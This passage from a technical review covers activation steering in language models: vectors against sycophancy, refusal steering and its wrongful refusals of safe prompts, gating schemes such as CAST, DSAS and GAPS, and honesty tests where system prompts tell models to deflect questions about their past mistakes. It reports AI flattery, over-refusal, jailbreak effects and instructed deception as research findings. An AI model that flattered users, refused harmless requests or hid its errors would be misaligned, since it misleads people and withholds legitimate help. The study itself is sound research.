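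Buchan wrote 50 statements on 25 topics, ranging from matters of taste to settled science, and sampled 20 answers to each. Buchan classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60 per cent of the time. Buchan added the steering vector, which points from agreement to disagreement, at layer 8. The main test used a dose of 2, the largest tested dose at which the answers stayed coherent. At a dose of 4, fewer than 68 per cent of the answers were valid.

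Buchan reports that agreement fell by 89 per cent on the sycophantic topics and by 14 per cent on the true statements. These figures appear to be percentage points, as in Buchan's other results. The table converts them to log-odds.

| | Sycophantic topics | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before steering | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Agreement after steering | 4.3% | 81.4% |
| Change in percentage points | −88.9 | −14.3 |
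| Change in log-odds | −5.7 | −1.6 |

Elsewhere, Buchan gives the loss on true statements as 20 per cent rather than 14, probably because the two figures cover different statements. The test included six true statements, which the model endorsed 88.9 per cent of the time on average before steering. It endorsed the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time only 55 per cent of the time. Without that statement, the average is 95.7 per cent, the starting point that Buchan gives for the 14 per cent loss. The 20 per cent loss probably covers all six. If it is also in percentage points, agreement with the dinosaur statement must have fallen from 55 per cent to below 10.

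The vector must have pushed harder on flattery than on factual agreement, because different starting points cannot explain the gap between the two groups. If steering had lowered the log-odds by 5.7 on every input, agreement with the true statements would have dropped to about 7 per cent, not 81. That estimate is uncertain for statements with near-total agreement, since 20 answers are too few to tell a true rate of 97 per cent from one of 99.9, and an input at 99.9 per cent could shift by 5.7 and still mostly comply. But two of the statements started lower. Before steering, the model agreed 83 per cent of the time that vaccines do not cause autism, and 95 per cent of the time that humans cause climate change. A shift of 5.7 would have cut these rates to about 2 and 6 per cent, which alone would have lowered the average of the five statements by 34 points, more than twice the measured loss.

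A lower dose did not remove the trade-off. In a separate sweep with ten answers per statement, a dose of 1 left agreement at 33 per cent on sycophantic topics and 78 per cent on true statements. Doubling the dose lowered agreement on sycophantic topics to 9 per cent, but it also lowered agreement with true statements by another six points, to 72 per cent.

The wording of the prompt also affected the loss. Buchan repeated the test at a dose of 1 on three matters of taste and three true statements. Each prompt had about 30 answers to the true statements. The vector still came from conversations in which the prompt cast the model as a friend.

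| Prompt | Sycophantic agreement | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

Steering did the most damage under the neutral prompt, where there was almost no flattery to correct. An engineer who tested the vector only on the friendly prompt would have seen a large benefit and a loss of three points.

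### Why the vector could not tell them apart

Buchan measured how differently the model represented flattery and factual agreement by comparing the ten main directions of variation in its activations for each. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the similarity was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when the same activations were divided at random.

The subtraction that produces the steering vector removes this difference. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for the kind of agreement. Flattery is at (0, 1), factual agreement at (0, −1) and disagreement at (4, 0). With equal numbers of each kind of agreement, the mean of the agreeing activations is (0, 0), so the vector is (4, 0). The second coordinate cancels out, and steering moves both kinds of agreement the same distance towards disagreement. Buchan's measurements resemble this example. The main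 directions for flattery captured 31 per cent of the steering vector's squared length, and those for factual agreement captured 33 per cent. A different vector would not fully solve the problem, since any fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount. The intervention could treat the two kinds differently at that layer only if the change it made depended on the activation.

This explains why steering reached factual agreement at all, but not why it affected flattery so much more. Buchan suggests that later computations may support factual answers more firmly than flattering ones. Alternatively, the difference may lie in a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose signals get diluted when the layer adds everything together. Neither idea has been tested. Flattery may also be a shallower form of agreement. Across the 25 topics, steering tended to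 have more effect where the model agreed with both sides more often (correlation 0.88, and 0.84 on 12 new topics). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because agreement with one side cannot fall when the model already rejects that side completely.

Buchan's attempt to repeat the steering test on Mistral 7B was inconclusive because the vector lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96 to 85 per cent. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) provides related evidence on conformity, in which a model changes its answer to match its peers. It compares harmful conformity, which replaces a right answer with a wrong one, with beneficial conformity, which does the reverse. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, a dose of 2 cut harmful conformity from 96 to 73 per cent and beneficial conformity from 98 to 85 per cent. Most of this slight apparent selectivity comes from the different starting points, unlike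 in Buchan's data. In log-odds, the falls are almost equal, at 2.2 for harmful conformity and 2.1 for beneficial conformity. At a dose of 4, they are 3.9 and 3.2.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

In the experiments by Braun and colleagues described earlier, about a third of all samples were *anti-steerable*, meaning the vector moved their scores the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether better training examples would fix this, using vectors built from seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples of the behaviour. No type was clearly best, and between 29 and 43 per cent of samples still moved the wrong way. Even among the six behaviours that responded best to steering, the figure was roughly 10 to 23 per cent.

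These percentages count every fall in the score, however small. A vector with no systematic effect would lower the score on about half the samples, so when 50 per cent of a behaviour's samples are anti-steerable, the vector may be failing to influence the behaviour rather than reversing it. The figures for the most steerable behaviours are better evidence of reversal, because the vector clearly worked on those behaviours on average.

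A compliant start is probably not the main reason some samples move the wrong way. If it were, the same samples should move the wrong way under every vector for a given behaviour. But Braun found that effects on individual samples correlated inconsistently between prompt types, and the effects of vectors built from five worked examples often correlated negatively with those of the others. An input harmed by one vector could benefit from another for the same behaviour. Comparing anti-steerable rates at different starting scores would test this more directly.

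*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses "anti-steerable" in a weaker sense, for the roughly one quarter of prompts whose scores barely moved at ordinary strengths, rather than for prompts whose scores moved the wrong way. A multiplier of 8 moved almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. Raising the dose to move these prompts would expose every other input to the same damage.

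### Refusal steering and safe prompts

Safe prompts that a model already answers are a natural control set for an intervention meant to make it refuse harmful requests. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of prompt on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, to find a feature associated with refusal, and held that feature at a fixed value on every input. The table gives results, in per cent, without steering and at two settings. XSTest contains safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

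| Measure | Unsteered | Setting 10 | Setting 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58 | 91 | 96 |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6 | 41 | 68 |
| Unsafe prompts refused (XSTest) | 91 | 92 | 94 |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 22 | 36 | 46 |
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 69 | 59 | 36 |
| Correct answers (GSM8K) | 83 | 70 | 36 |

On WildGuard, the lower setting raised the log-odds of refusal by 1.9 for unsafe prompts and 2.4 for safe ones, so the intervention was no more selective than a general push towards refusal. On XSTest, the model already refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, and the higher setting raised correct refusals by less than four points but wrongful refusals by 24 points. The model never refused a benchmark question, so its lower scores in knowledge and mathematics must have a different cause, such as damage to computations that share the same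 feature.

This lack of selectivity extends beyond one feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tests several refusal directions on prompts chosen so that the model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Because the two refusal rates started equal, a difference in final rates would reflect selectivity rather than headroom. Both rates rose with the dose for every direction. The curves for different directions were distinguishable at moderate strengths but nearly identical at high ones.

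Steering in the opposite direction, to reduce wrongful refusals, can do harm that is harder to see. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that models steered this way still refused most plainly worded harmful requests. But steering consistently lowered refusal rates when the same kind of request followed a jailbreak prompt, which tries to trick a model into answering. One possible explanation is that steering weakened refusal on all harmful requests, but refusal of the plain ones was strong enough beforehand that most were still refused. A fall in the probability of refusal from 99.99 to 99 per cent is a loss of 4.6 in log-odds, yet a test with 100 requests would hardly detect it.

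### Ceilings and retests

Two statistical effects can make an intervention look more harmful to compliant inputs than it is. The first is the *ceiling effect*. An input that already complies 100 per cent of the time cannot improve, so any change in its score is a loss. Suppose steering raises or lowers the log-odds of compliance by 2 at random, with equal probability. An input that starts at 95 per cent moves to either 99.3 or 72 per cent. The average is 86 per cent, a loss of nine points, even though the average change in log-odds is zero. The loss is real for anyone who uses the model, but it does not show that the vector pushed past the target behaviour, because a random disturbance would cause the same loss.

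A random control vector of the same length can help separate the effect of a vector's direction from general disturbance. In Buchan's study, random vectors produced a difference of only 7 points between flattery and factual agreement, compared with 75 for the real vector, so general disturbance cannot explain that gap. Floor effects can instead hide a vector's effect. Buchan's model agreed with false scientific claims less than 6 per cent of the time, so a test that used only those claims would have shown almost no effect and made the vector look harmless.

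The second effect is *regression to the mean*. Suppose a model complies with each of 1,000 inputs 80 per cent of the time, and a researcher samples ten answers to each. About 107 of the inputs will score ten out of ten by luck (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). If the researcher selects those as inputs that "already comply" and tests them again, they will average 80 per cent even without steering. If the second test includes steering, the researcher will record 20 points of harm that steering did not cause.

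Real test sets contain inputs with different compliance rates, so the bias is usually smaller. If half the inputs comply 99 per cent of the time and half 80 per cent, those that comply in all ten trials have an average true rate of 97 per cent, so the false harm is three points. This is still as large as the loss on true statements under Buchan's friendly prompt.

The studies differ in how far these effects could have distorted their results:

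- Im and Li selected questions by the model's computed probabilities rather than by sampled answers, so a retest without steering would give the same scores and regression to the mean cannot explain the losses. The ceiling effect can explain some of them, because the selected questions all started above 50 per cent and had more room to fall than to rise.
- Buchan's main comparison is open to both effects. The same sampled answers seem to have served to classify the sycophantic topics and to set their starting rate, which would slightly exaggerate the fall in flattery. The bias is far too small to account for 89 points. The true statements were mostly at the ceiling, but the difference between 3 and 30 points of loss under two prompts cannot come from the ceiling alone, since both groups started at 100 per cent.
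- Braun scored all samples, without selecting any, and used differences in logits, which have no upper limit. Neither effect applies.
- O'Brien and colleagues also used whole test sets. Refusals of safe WildGuard prompts started near the floor and had little room to fall, but a rise from 6 to 68 per cent is too large to be a random disturbance around that floor.

Kelkar and colleagues' steered model got all 16 factual claims right, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. A model with a true accuracy of 86 per cent would get the same score about one time in twelve, so the result is compatible with a loss as large as the 14 points that Buchan measured.

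Retesting the selected inputs without steering shows how much of a loss is regression to the mean. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a related control, comparing each steered result with a zero-dose run that has the same random seed. For compliant inputs, the zero-dose run must be separate from the one used to select them, or the baseline will still include scores that were high by chance.

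## Conditional schemes: deciding whether to intervene

The simplest way to avoid these losses on compliant inputs is not to steer them. A *conditional scheme* uses a *gate*, a rule or classifier that determines whether, or how strongly, to intervene on each input. A perfect gate would prevent all harm to compliant inputs, but real gates make mistakes. When most inputs already comply, even a low error rate can mean that most of the inputs steered did not need it.

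### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones as well. Their method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), uses two vectors. The *behaviour vector* is an ordinary steering vector that pushes the model towards refusal. The *condition vector* never changes an activation. It represents a class of prompts, such as harmful ones, and serves only for comparison. The method works as follows:

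1. To build the condition vector, the researchers collected 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories of harm and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each prompt at a given layer, then took the direction along which these averages varied most.
2. For a new prompt, the software computes a similarity score, the cosine of the angle between the activation h and its projection onto the condition vector.
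3. It compares the score with a threshold, θ.
4. Harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones at some layers and lower at others, so the gate also needs a direction of comparison. The researchers tried many combinations of layer, threshold and direction, and kept the one that best separated the training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate fires when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.
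5. If the gate fires, the software adds the behaviour vector at a chosen set of layers, for the rest of the answer. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

The new activation is therefore h + f·αv, where f is 1 if the gate fires and 0 if it does not. Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused by each of three models they tested.

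| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The same behaviour vector raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts when it was applied without the gate. The gated models' refusal rates came close to those of Llama 2 Chat 13B, a model with extensive safety training, which refused 88 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

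The harmless test prompts were easy, however, because they came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless training prompts, and few of them resemble a harmful request. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that a detector separated harmful prompts from everyday instructions almost perfectly. But on the hardest category of XSTest, where harmless prompts sound harmful, a detector trained without that category scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one only 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

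The cosine also discards information about an activation's length. In the toy model, projections onto the steering vector separate the positive examples (5.8 and 8.2) from the negative ones (1.4 and 2.6). No cosine threshold separates them, because the positive examples have cosines of 0.995 and 0.953 and the negative ones have cosines of 0.990 and 0.822. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and often separate by direction, but a cosine gate will miss any difference that lies mainly in length.

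### A graded gate at every layer

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the on-off decision with a number between 0 and 1. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic classifier for each steered layer. The classifier's output, g, estimates the probability that an activation comes from text showing the unwanted behaviour. If T(h) is the activation that some steering method would produce, DSAS uses a mixture of the original and the steered version:

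h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

For an ordinary steering vector, T(h) = h + αv, and the mixture simplifies to h + gαv. A gate value of g = 0.3 therefore delivers 30 per cent of the dose.

The classifiers learn from the average activation of each training sentence because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic. At run time, however, they score each token separately. They also score activations that earlier layers have already steered. Once those layers have moved an activation out of the unwanted region, the gates in later layers give it a lower value and steer it less.

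If a classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, its output stays near 0.5 and every token receives about half the dose. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method then falls back on ordinary steering, but compliant inputs lose their protection. An engineer can avoid this by skipping layers where the classifier's accuracy is low.

DSAS needs three sets of examples. The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, the target set shows the wanted one, and the control set contains inputs that steering should leave alone. The steering method learns to move activations from source to target, and the gate learns to tell source from control.

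The control set should equal the target set when the target behaviour is broad. If the aim is to reduce toxicity, almost any civil text is acceptable as a target and should also be left unchanged, so the same kind of sentence can serve both purposes. When the target is narrow, the two sets must differ. In one experiment, the source sentences were about bananas, the target sentences were refusals to discuss bananas, and the control sentences resembled the source sentences but covered other subjects, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat. Because a sentence about cats looks nothing like a refusal, a gate trained only to tell banana sentences from refusals would probably class it as a banana sentence and steer it.

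Given the opening "Once upon a time", the unsteered model began a story about an old man in a forest. An ungated difference-of-means vector turned the continuation into a description of a programming task. With DSAS and the right control set, the model wrote about an old man with many children, even though the steering was twice as strong.

Buchan's vector against sycophancy also has a narrow target, disagreement, so a gate for it would need a control set that includes honest agreement.

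In their main experiment, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 sentences in each set and measured how often models continued provocative prompts with toxic text. To compare methods fairly, they chose the dose that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on Wikipedia by more than 5 per cent or lowering the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by more than 3 per cent. The table includes AlphaSteer, described below, and MERA, which scales each correction by its distance from a boundary. The first three numeric columns show toxicity in per cent, and the last shows accuracy on MMLU.

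| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 | 74.2 |
| Difference of means, no gate | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 | 73.1 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 73.0 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 74.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 72.7 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 72.1 |

DSAS lowered toxicity on all three models, and did the same for two other steering methods. Capability is similar in most rows because every method was allowed the same loss of capability. A gated vector can run at a higher dose before it reaches that limit, so the benefit of the gate appears as lower toxicity.

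A gate did not guarantee a better result. The ungated vector beat CAST by almost ten points on Gemma, and beat AlphaSteer on two of the three models. The comparison may be unfair to CAST and AlphaSteer, which were designed for refusal. It also provides little evidence about inputs that already comply. Roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the unsteered continuations in the toxicity test were already harmless, and the toxicity score does not show whether steering made them worse.

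### Gates for tokens and single dimensions

A harmful request is usually harmful as a whole, so one decision per prompt makes sense. For other behaviours, only a few words may need correction. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MAT-Steer, a method that gives each token its own gate value for each target behaviour. The gate is again a logistic function of the activation, but it is trained jointly with the steering vector.

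One term in the training objective rewards moving negative activations until their distribution matches that of the positive ones. Another term, which the difference of means lacks, penalises the sum of squared gate values on positive activations. This discourages the gate from opening on tokens that already show the behaviour. Unlike a constant shift, a gate lets training lower the dose on positive examples and keep it high on the rest.

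On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 49.9 to 61.9 per cent. With the matching term alone, accuracy was 53.8 per cent, and adding the penalty on steering positive activations raised it to 55.5. So protecting tokens that already complied did not reduce accuracy overall, and may have improved it slightly. Comparing the gate with steering every token would test it more directly, but the paper's comparison is inconclusive because the baseline score comes from a Qwen model and MAT-Steer's comes from Llama.

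Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, apply the same reasoning to the individual numbers that make up an activation. They point out that CAST and DSAS, once active, still add the whole steering vector, although some dimensions carry no information about the behaviour and others already have suitable values. GAPS adds two gates for each dimension:

- A fixed gate excludes dimensions whose values do not differ reliably between wanted and unwanted examples.
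- A changing gate compares the current value with two bell curves, one fitted to wanted examples and one to unwanted examples. It steers the dimension only if the unwanted curve makes the value more likely.

Suppose a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 5 in civil text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The changing gate then steers that dimension when its value is below 3.5. The next table gives the percentage of toxic continuations with and without these gates, under the same kind of limits on capability loss as before.

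| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| DSAS | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| DSAS with the fixed gate | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| DSAS with the changing gate | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| DSAS with both | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Fereidouni and colleagues ran eight such comparisons across two models, two tasks and two underlying methods, and the best variant in each included the changing gate. Checking whether dimensions were expressing a behaviour at that moment helped more than knowing which dimensions could express it.

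Finer gates make more decisions, so they make more mistakes. If a gate misfires on 1 per cent of tokens independently, it will misfire at least once in 87 per cent of 200-token answers. How much a misfire matters depends on how long its effect lasts. When CAST misfires, the vector stays on for the rest of the answer, whereas a token-level gate can close again at the next token. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026), researchers injected a steering vector at random wrong moments into models that hold spoken conversations. Answer quality fell gradually as these brief misfires became more frequent.

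### A gate built into the transformation

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, object that threshold gates rely on hand-made conditions with little theory behind them. Their method replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, so that the steered activation is

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the dose. They want Δh to be close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector r for malicious ones.

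To meet the first requirement, Sheng and colleagues use the *null space* of the benign activations, the set of directions along which none of those activations has any component. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation h that lies in the null space, so Ph is zero for every benign example. Their Δ applies P first, then a second matrix fitted to map what remains of the malicious activations to r.

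Suppose activations have three coordinates, the third of which is zero for every benign prompt, and the only malicious example is (1, 2, 4). P turns this example into (0, 0, 4), and the second matrix maps the result to r. The intervention then leaves a new prompt at (5, 3, 0) unchanged and adds half of r to one at (1, 2, 2).

Every malicious example has the same target, the refusal vector r, so the fitted matrix always gives Δh = (w·h)r for some vector w in the null space. AlphaSteer is therefore a fixed refusal vector multiplied by a gate, w·h. Unlike the gate in DSAS, this one has no upper limit and can be negative.

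The mathematical guarantee covers only the benign activations in the sample. A new benign prompt will be steered if it has a component along w. In a model with thousands of dimensions, 32 benign activations span at most 32 dimensions, which leaves nearly all of the space unprotected. This may partly explain AlphaSteer's weaker results in the toxicity comparison, which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute to overfitting by a matrix with too many parameters. A very large benign sample, however, usually has some component along every direction, so the method must use directions where the benign components are small, and the protection becomes approximate.

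### When most inputs already comply

Suppose a model receives 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are non-compliant. A gate catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly fires on 5 per cent of the 9,800 compliant inputs.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant inputs steered | 200 | 180 |
| Compliant inputs steered | 9,800 | 490 |
| Share of steered inputs that needed it | 2% | 27% |

The gate spares 9,310 compliant inputs, yet nearly three quarters of the inputs it steers still did not need it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the average harm to a compliant input, c, compares with the average benefit to a non-compliant one, b. With the gate, the net benefit is 180b − 490c, which is positive only if c/b is below 180/490, or about 0.37. Without it, the net benefit is 200b − 9,800c, and the limit is about 0.02. In general, steering stops paying when

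c/b = (non-compliant inputs / compliant inputs) × (catch rate / misfire rate)

The second factor is 90/5 = 18 for this gate and 1 for no gate, so steering with the gate is still worthwhile at up to 18 times as much harm as steering without it. If the harm is very small, steering every input is better, because the gate misses 20 inputs that would have benefited. The two policies break even when c/b is 20/9,310, or about 0.002.

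Tests with equal numbers of both kinds of input hide this problem. If half of the inputs were non-compliant, the limit for the same gate would be 18 instead of 0.37. Lee and colleagues chose CAST's threshold on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If only 2 per cent of requests were harmful, their results would mean that, for every 10,000 requests, steering made Qwen refuse about 90 more harmful ones and about 216 more harmless ones. Steering would still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal did less than 0.42 times the harm of answering a harmful request. Many people would accept that trade, but the estimate is rough because only 11 of the 500 harmless prompts in the test were refused. If the gate in the example misfired on 20 per cent of compliant inputs instead of 5, its limit would fall from 0.37 to 0.09.

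An engineer can adjust the threshold to the expected share of non-compliant inputs. GAPS assumes that wanted and unwanted text are equally common, and Fereidouni and colleagues suggest changing this assumption when most text is benign. In the example with averages of 2 and 5, assuming that only 2 per cent of text is toxic lowers the threshold from 3.5 to 2.2. The gate then wrongly steers 0.3 per cent of civil values instead of 7 per cent, but it misses 42 per cent of toxic values instead of 7 per cent.

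A graded gate can also limit the damage. Where harm grows with the square of the dose, as the loss on ordinary text does at small doses, spreading a total dose thinly over many inputs does less harm than concentrating it on a few. Suppose a full dose to one compliant input does one unit of harm. An on-off gate that misfires on 5 per cent of the 9,800 compliant inputs then does 490 units of harm. A graded gate that gives each of them 5 per cent of the dose delivers the same total dose but does only 24.5 units.

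### When the gate is right

Inputs correctly selected for steering can still need different doses. CAST gives the same dose to a prompt just past the threshold as to one far beyond it, but in the two-answer model, an input that starts at 1 per cent compliance needs more than three times the dose of one that starts at 20 per cent to reach even odds. DSAS varies the dose with the classifier's confidence that something is wrong. Two activations classified with 99 and 99.9 per cent confidence therefore receive almost the same dose, even if one is much further from where it should be.

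Steering can also fail to produce the behaviour after the gate has correctly identified the input. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines why models answer harmful requests in languages such as Amharic and Yoruba that they would refuse in English. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 88 per cent in ten widely used languages and 44 per cent in six languages with little training data. Yet a direction learned from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other six, usually well, so the models evidently represented the harm even though they often did not refuse.

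Aziz and colleagues built a gate from this signal and adjusted its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. The gate added the harmfulness direction to prompts it classed as harmful and removed that direction from the others. On average, the refusal rate rose to 67 per cent for harmful prompts and from 10 to 13 per cent for harmless ones. For the harmful prompts that the models still answered, the table breaks down the failures by cause.

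| Model | Gate classed the prompt as harmless | Gate fired, but the model still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 50% |

A better classifier would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but only a third of Qwen's. The rest of Qwen's failures require a stronger dose or a different intervention.

CAST did worse in the same experiment, even with examples from each language. It raised the refusal rate to 52 per cent for harmful prompts and 18 per cent for harmless ones, but the gap between the two was no wider than without steering. With its original training data, it made Llama refuse 89 per cent of harmful prompts in Sinhala and 81 per cent of harmless ones. A gate that works on familiar prompts can lose nearly all its selectivity on unfamiliar ones, even when the prompts are not adversarial.

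A gate may identify an input's topic correctly without detecting whether the input already complies. CAST's condition vector detects harmful requests, including those that the model already refuses. Qwen refused 46 per cent of the harmful test prompts without any steering, and an accurate gate would still fire on those. Steering these prompts further towards refusal may do little damage, but this depends on the task.

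In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a gate that detects the type of input. They asked models whether short logical arguments were valid, a task in which models tend to confuse validity with plausibility. A negative dose of their vector generally made models more accurate on valid arguments, and a positive dose made them more accurate on invalid ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, these effects cancelled out, and the best fixed dose was zero. The gate chose the sign of the dose by comparing each argument's activation with stored training examples and taking a majority vote among the nearest ones. Accuracy rose from 78 to 93 per cent.

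This gate steers every argument, including those the model would have judged correctly. The extra push does no harm when the gate is right, because the only answers are "valid" and "invalid", so a correct answer cannot be exaggerated, but when the gate is wrong it can overturn a correct answer. The gate also classifies each argument as valid or invalid, which is the model's own task, so much of the improvement may come from passing the gate's classification on to the output.

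Intervening unnecessarily is riskier with sycophancy. A gate that fires whenever a user states an opinion would also fire when the opinion is true, and a full dose could then turn honest agreement into disagreement. Buchan found that flattery and factual agreement have different internal representations, which suggests that a classifier could learn to tell them apart. Its training labels would have to come from the unsteered model's own answers, marked as flattering or honest. Because compliance depends on both the prompt and the model, engineers might have to collect new labels whenever either changes.

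## Magnitude-aware schemes: correcting by the distance to a target

Even when a gate selects the right inputs, the correction applied to them can be too large or too small. A *magnitude-aware scheme* computes each correction from the distance between the current activation and a target or boundary. This requires only the projection of a token's activation onto the steering vector. If that projection is ρ and the target is s, adding (s − ρ)v̂, where v̂ is the steering vector divided by its length, brings the projection to exactly s and changes nothing in directions orthogonal to v̂.

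In the toy model, the negative examples have projections of 1.4 and 2.6, and the lower of the two positive examples has 5.8. With 5.8 as the target, the negative examples need pushes of 4.4 and 3.2 and the positive examples need none, whereas a dose of α = 1 pushed all four by 5.

### Targets and mirrors

Herbster and colleagues compared a fixed push with two methods that depend on the projection. Their logistic classifier supplies both the direction v̂ and the position m of the honesty boundary, the projection at which it assigns equal probability to honest and dishonest responses.

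*Steering with a fixed coefficient* is ordinary steering, h′ = h + αv, with v scaled so that its length equals the gap between the two groups' average projections.

*Steer-to-Target-Projection* (StTP) changes only tokens below the boundary and moves all of them to the same target:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where s = μ₊ + ασ₊

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest responses' projections, so α sets how far the target lies beyond that mean.

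*Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* (StMP) reflects tokens across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

At α = 1, a token ends as far above the boundary as it started below it. In general, its new projection is m + (2α − 1)(m − ρ). The table shows where three tokens end up when the boundary is 0 and StTP's target is 3.

| Method | Token at −4 | Token at −0.2 | Token at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push of 4 | 0 | 3.8 | 6 |
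| StTP | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| StMP, α = 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| StMP, α = 4 | 28 | 1.4 | 2 |

The fixed push moves the worst token to the boundary and the compliant one from 2 to 6. StTP and StMP both leave the compliant token unchanged, but they differ near the boundary. StTP moves a token at −0.01 by 3.01 and doesn't move one at 0.01, so tokens with almost the same projection can receive very different edits. StMP's edit shrinks to zero as a token approaches the boundary.

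StMP can overshoot on tokens that start far below the boundary. Herbster and colleagues used α = 4 for honesty, which moves every token below the boundary to the other side, seven times as far from it as before. The token at −4 lands at 28, far past the target of 3. In this example, StMP at α = 4 moves any token below about −0.43 further than StTP does. It also reverses the order of the tokens it changes, so the one that started furthest from honesty ends with the highest projection.

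They also used a large dose for StTP, α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. This somewhat overstates the distance, because σ₊ measures variation between whole responses and individual tokens vary more. Both settings still probably cause activation overshoot on the tokens they change. Basing the push on the starting point does not by itself keep the result within the normal range.

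### Honesty and compassion under hostile instructions

Herbster and colleagues tested the three methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The honesty test had 112 scenarios. In each, the system prompt gave the model a role, described a mistake it had made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions. A user affected by the mistake then asked about it. In the compassion test, the system prompt told the model to be dismissive, and 40 users described emotional difficulties. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and dose with the best trait score among those that kept coherence to at least 90 per cent of its normal level. The table gives the trait scores and two unsteered baselines.

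| Model and trait | Good prompt, unsteered | Hostile prompt, unsteered | Fixed | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour, but StMP recovered the least honesty. It closed 55 per cent of the honesty gap between the two baselines on Llama and 37 per cent on Qwen, while the fixed push closed 74 and 78 per cent. The honesty doses for StTP and StMP were the largest tested, so their dose-response curves may peak at higher doses.

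Much of the benefit came from steering the prompt tokens. When the researchers steered only the generated tokens, honesty on Llama reached 38 to 42 instead of 62 to 77. They suggest that steering the prompt tokens weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to answer.

Herbster and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks without any hostile instruction, as a control to see what steering does to inputs that need no correction. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to everyday requests, so a win rate of 0.50 means parity. The next table gives the results for Llama at the chosen doses.

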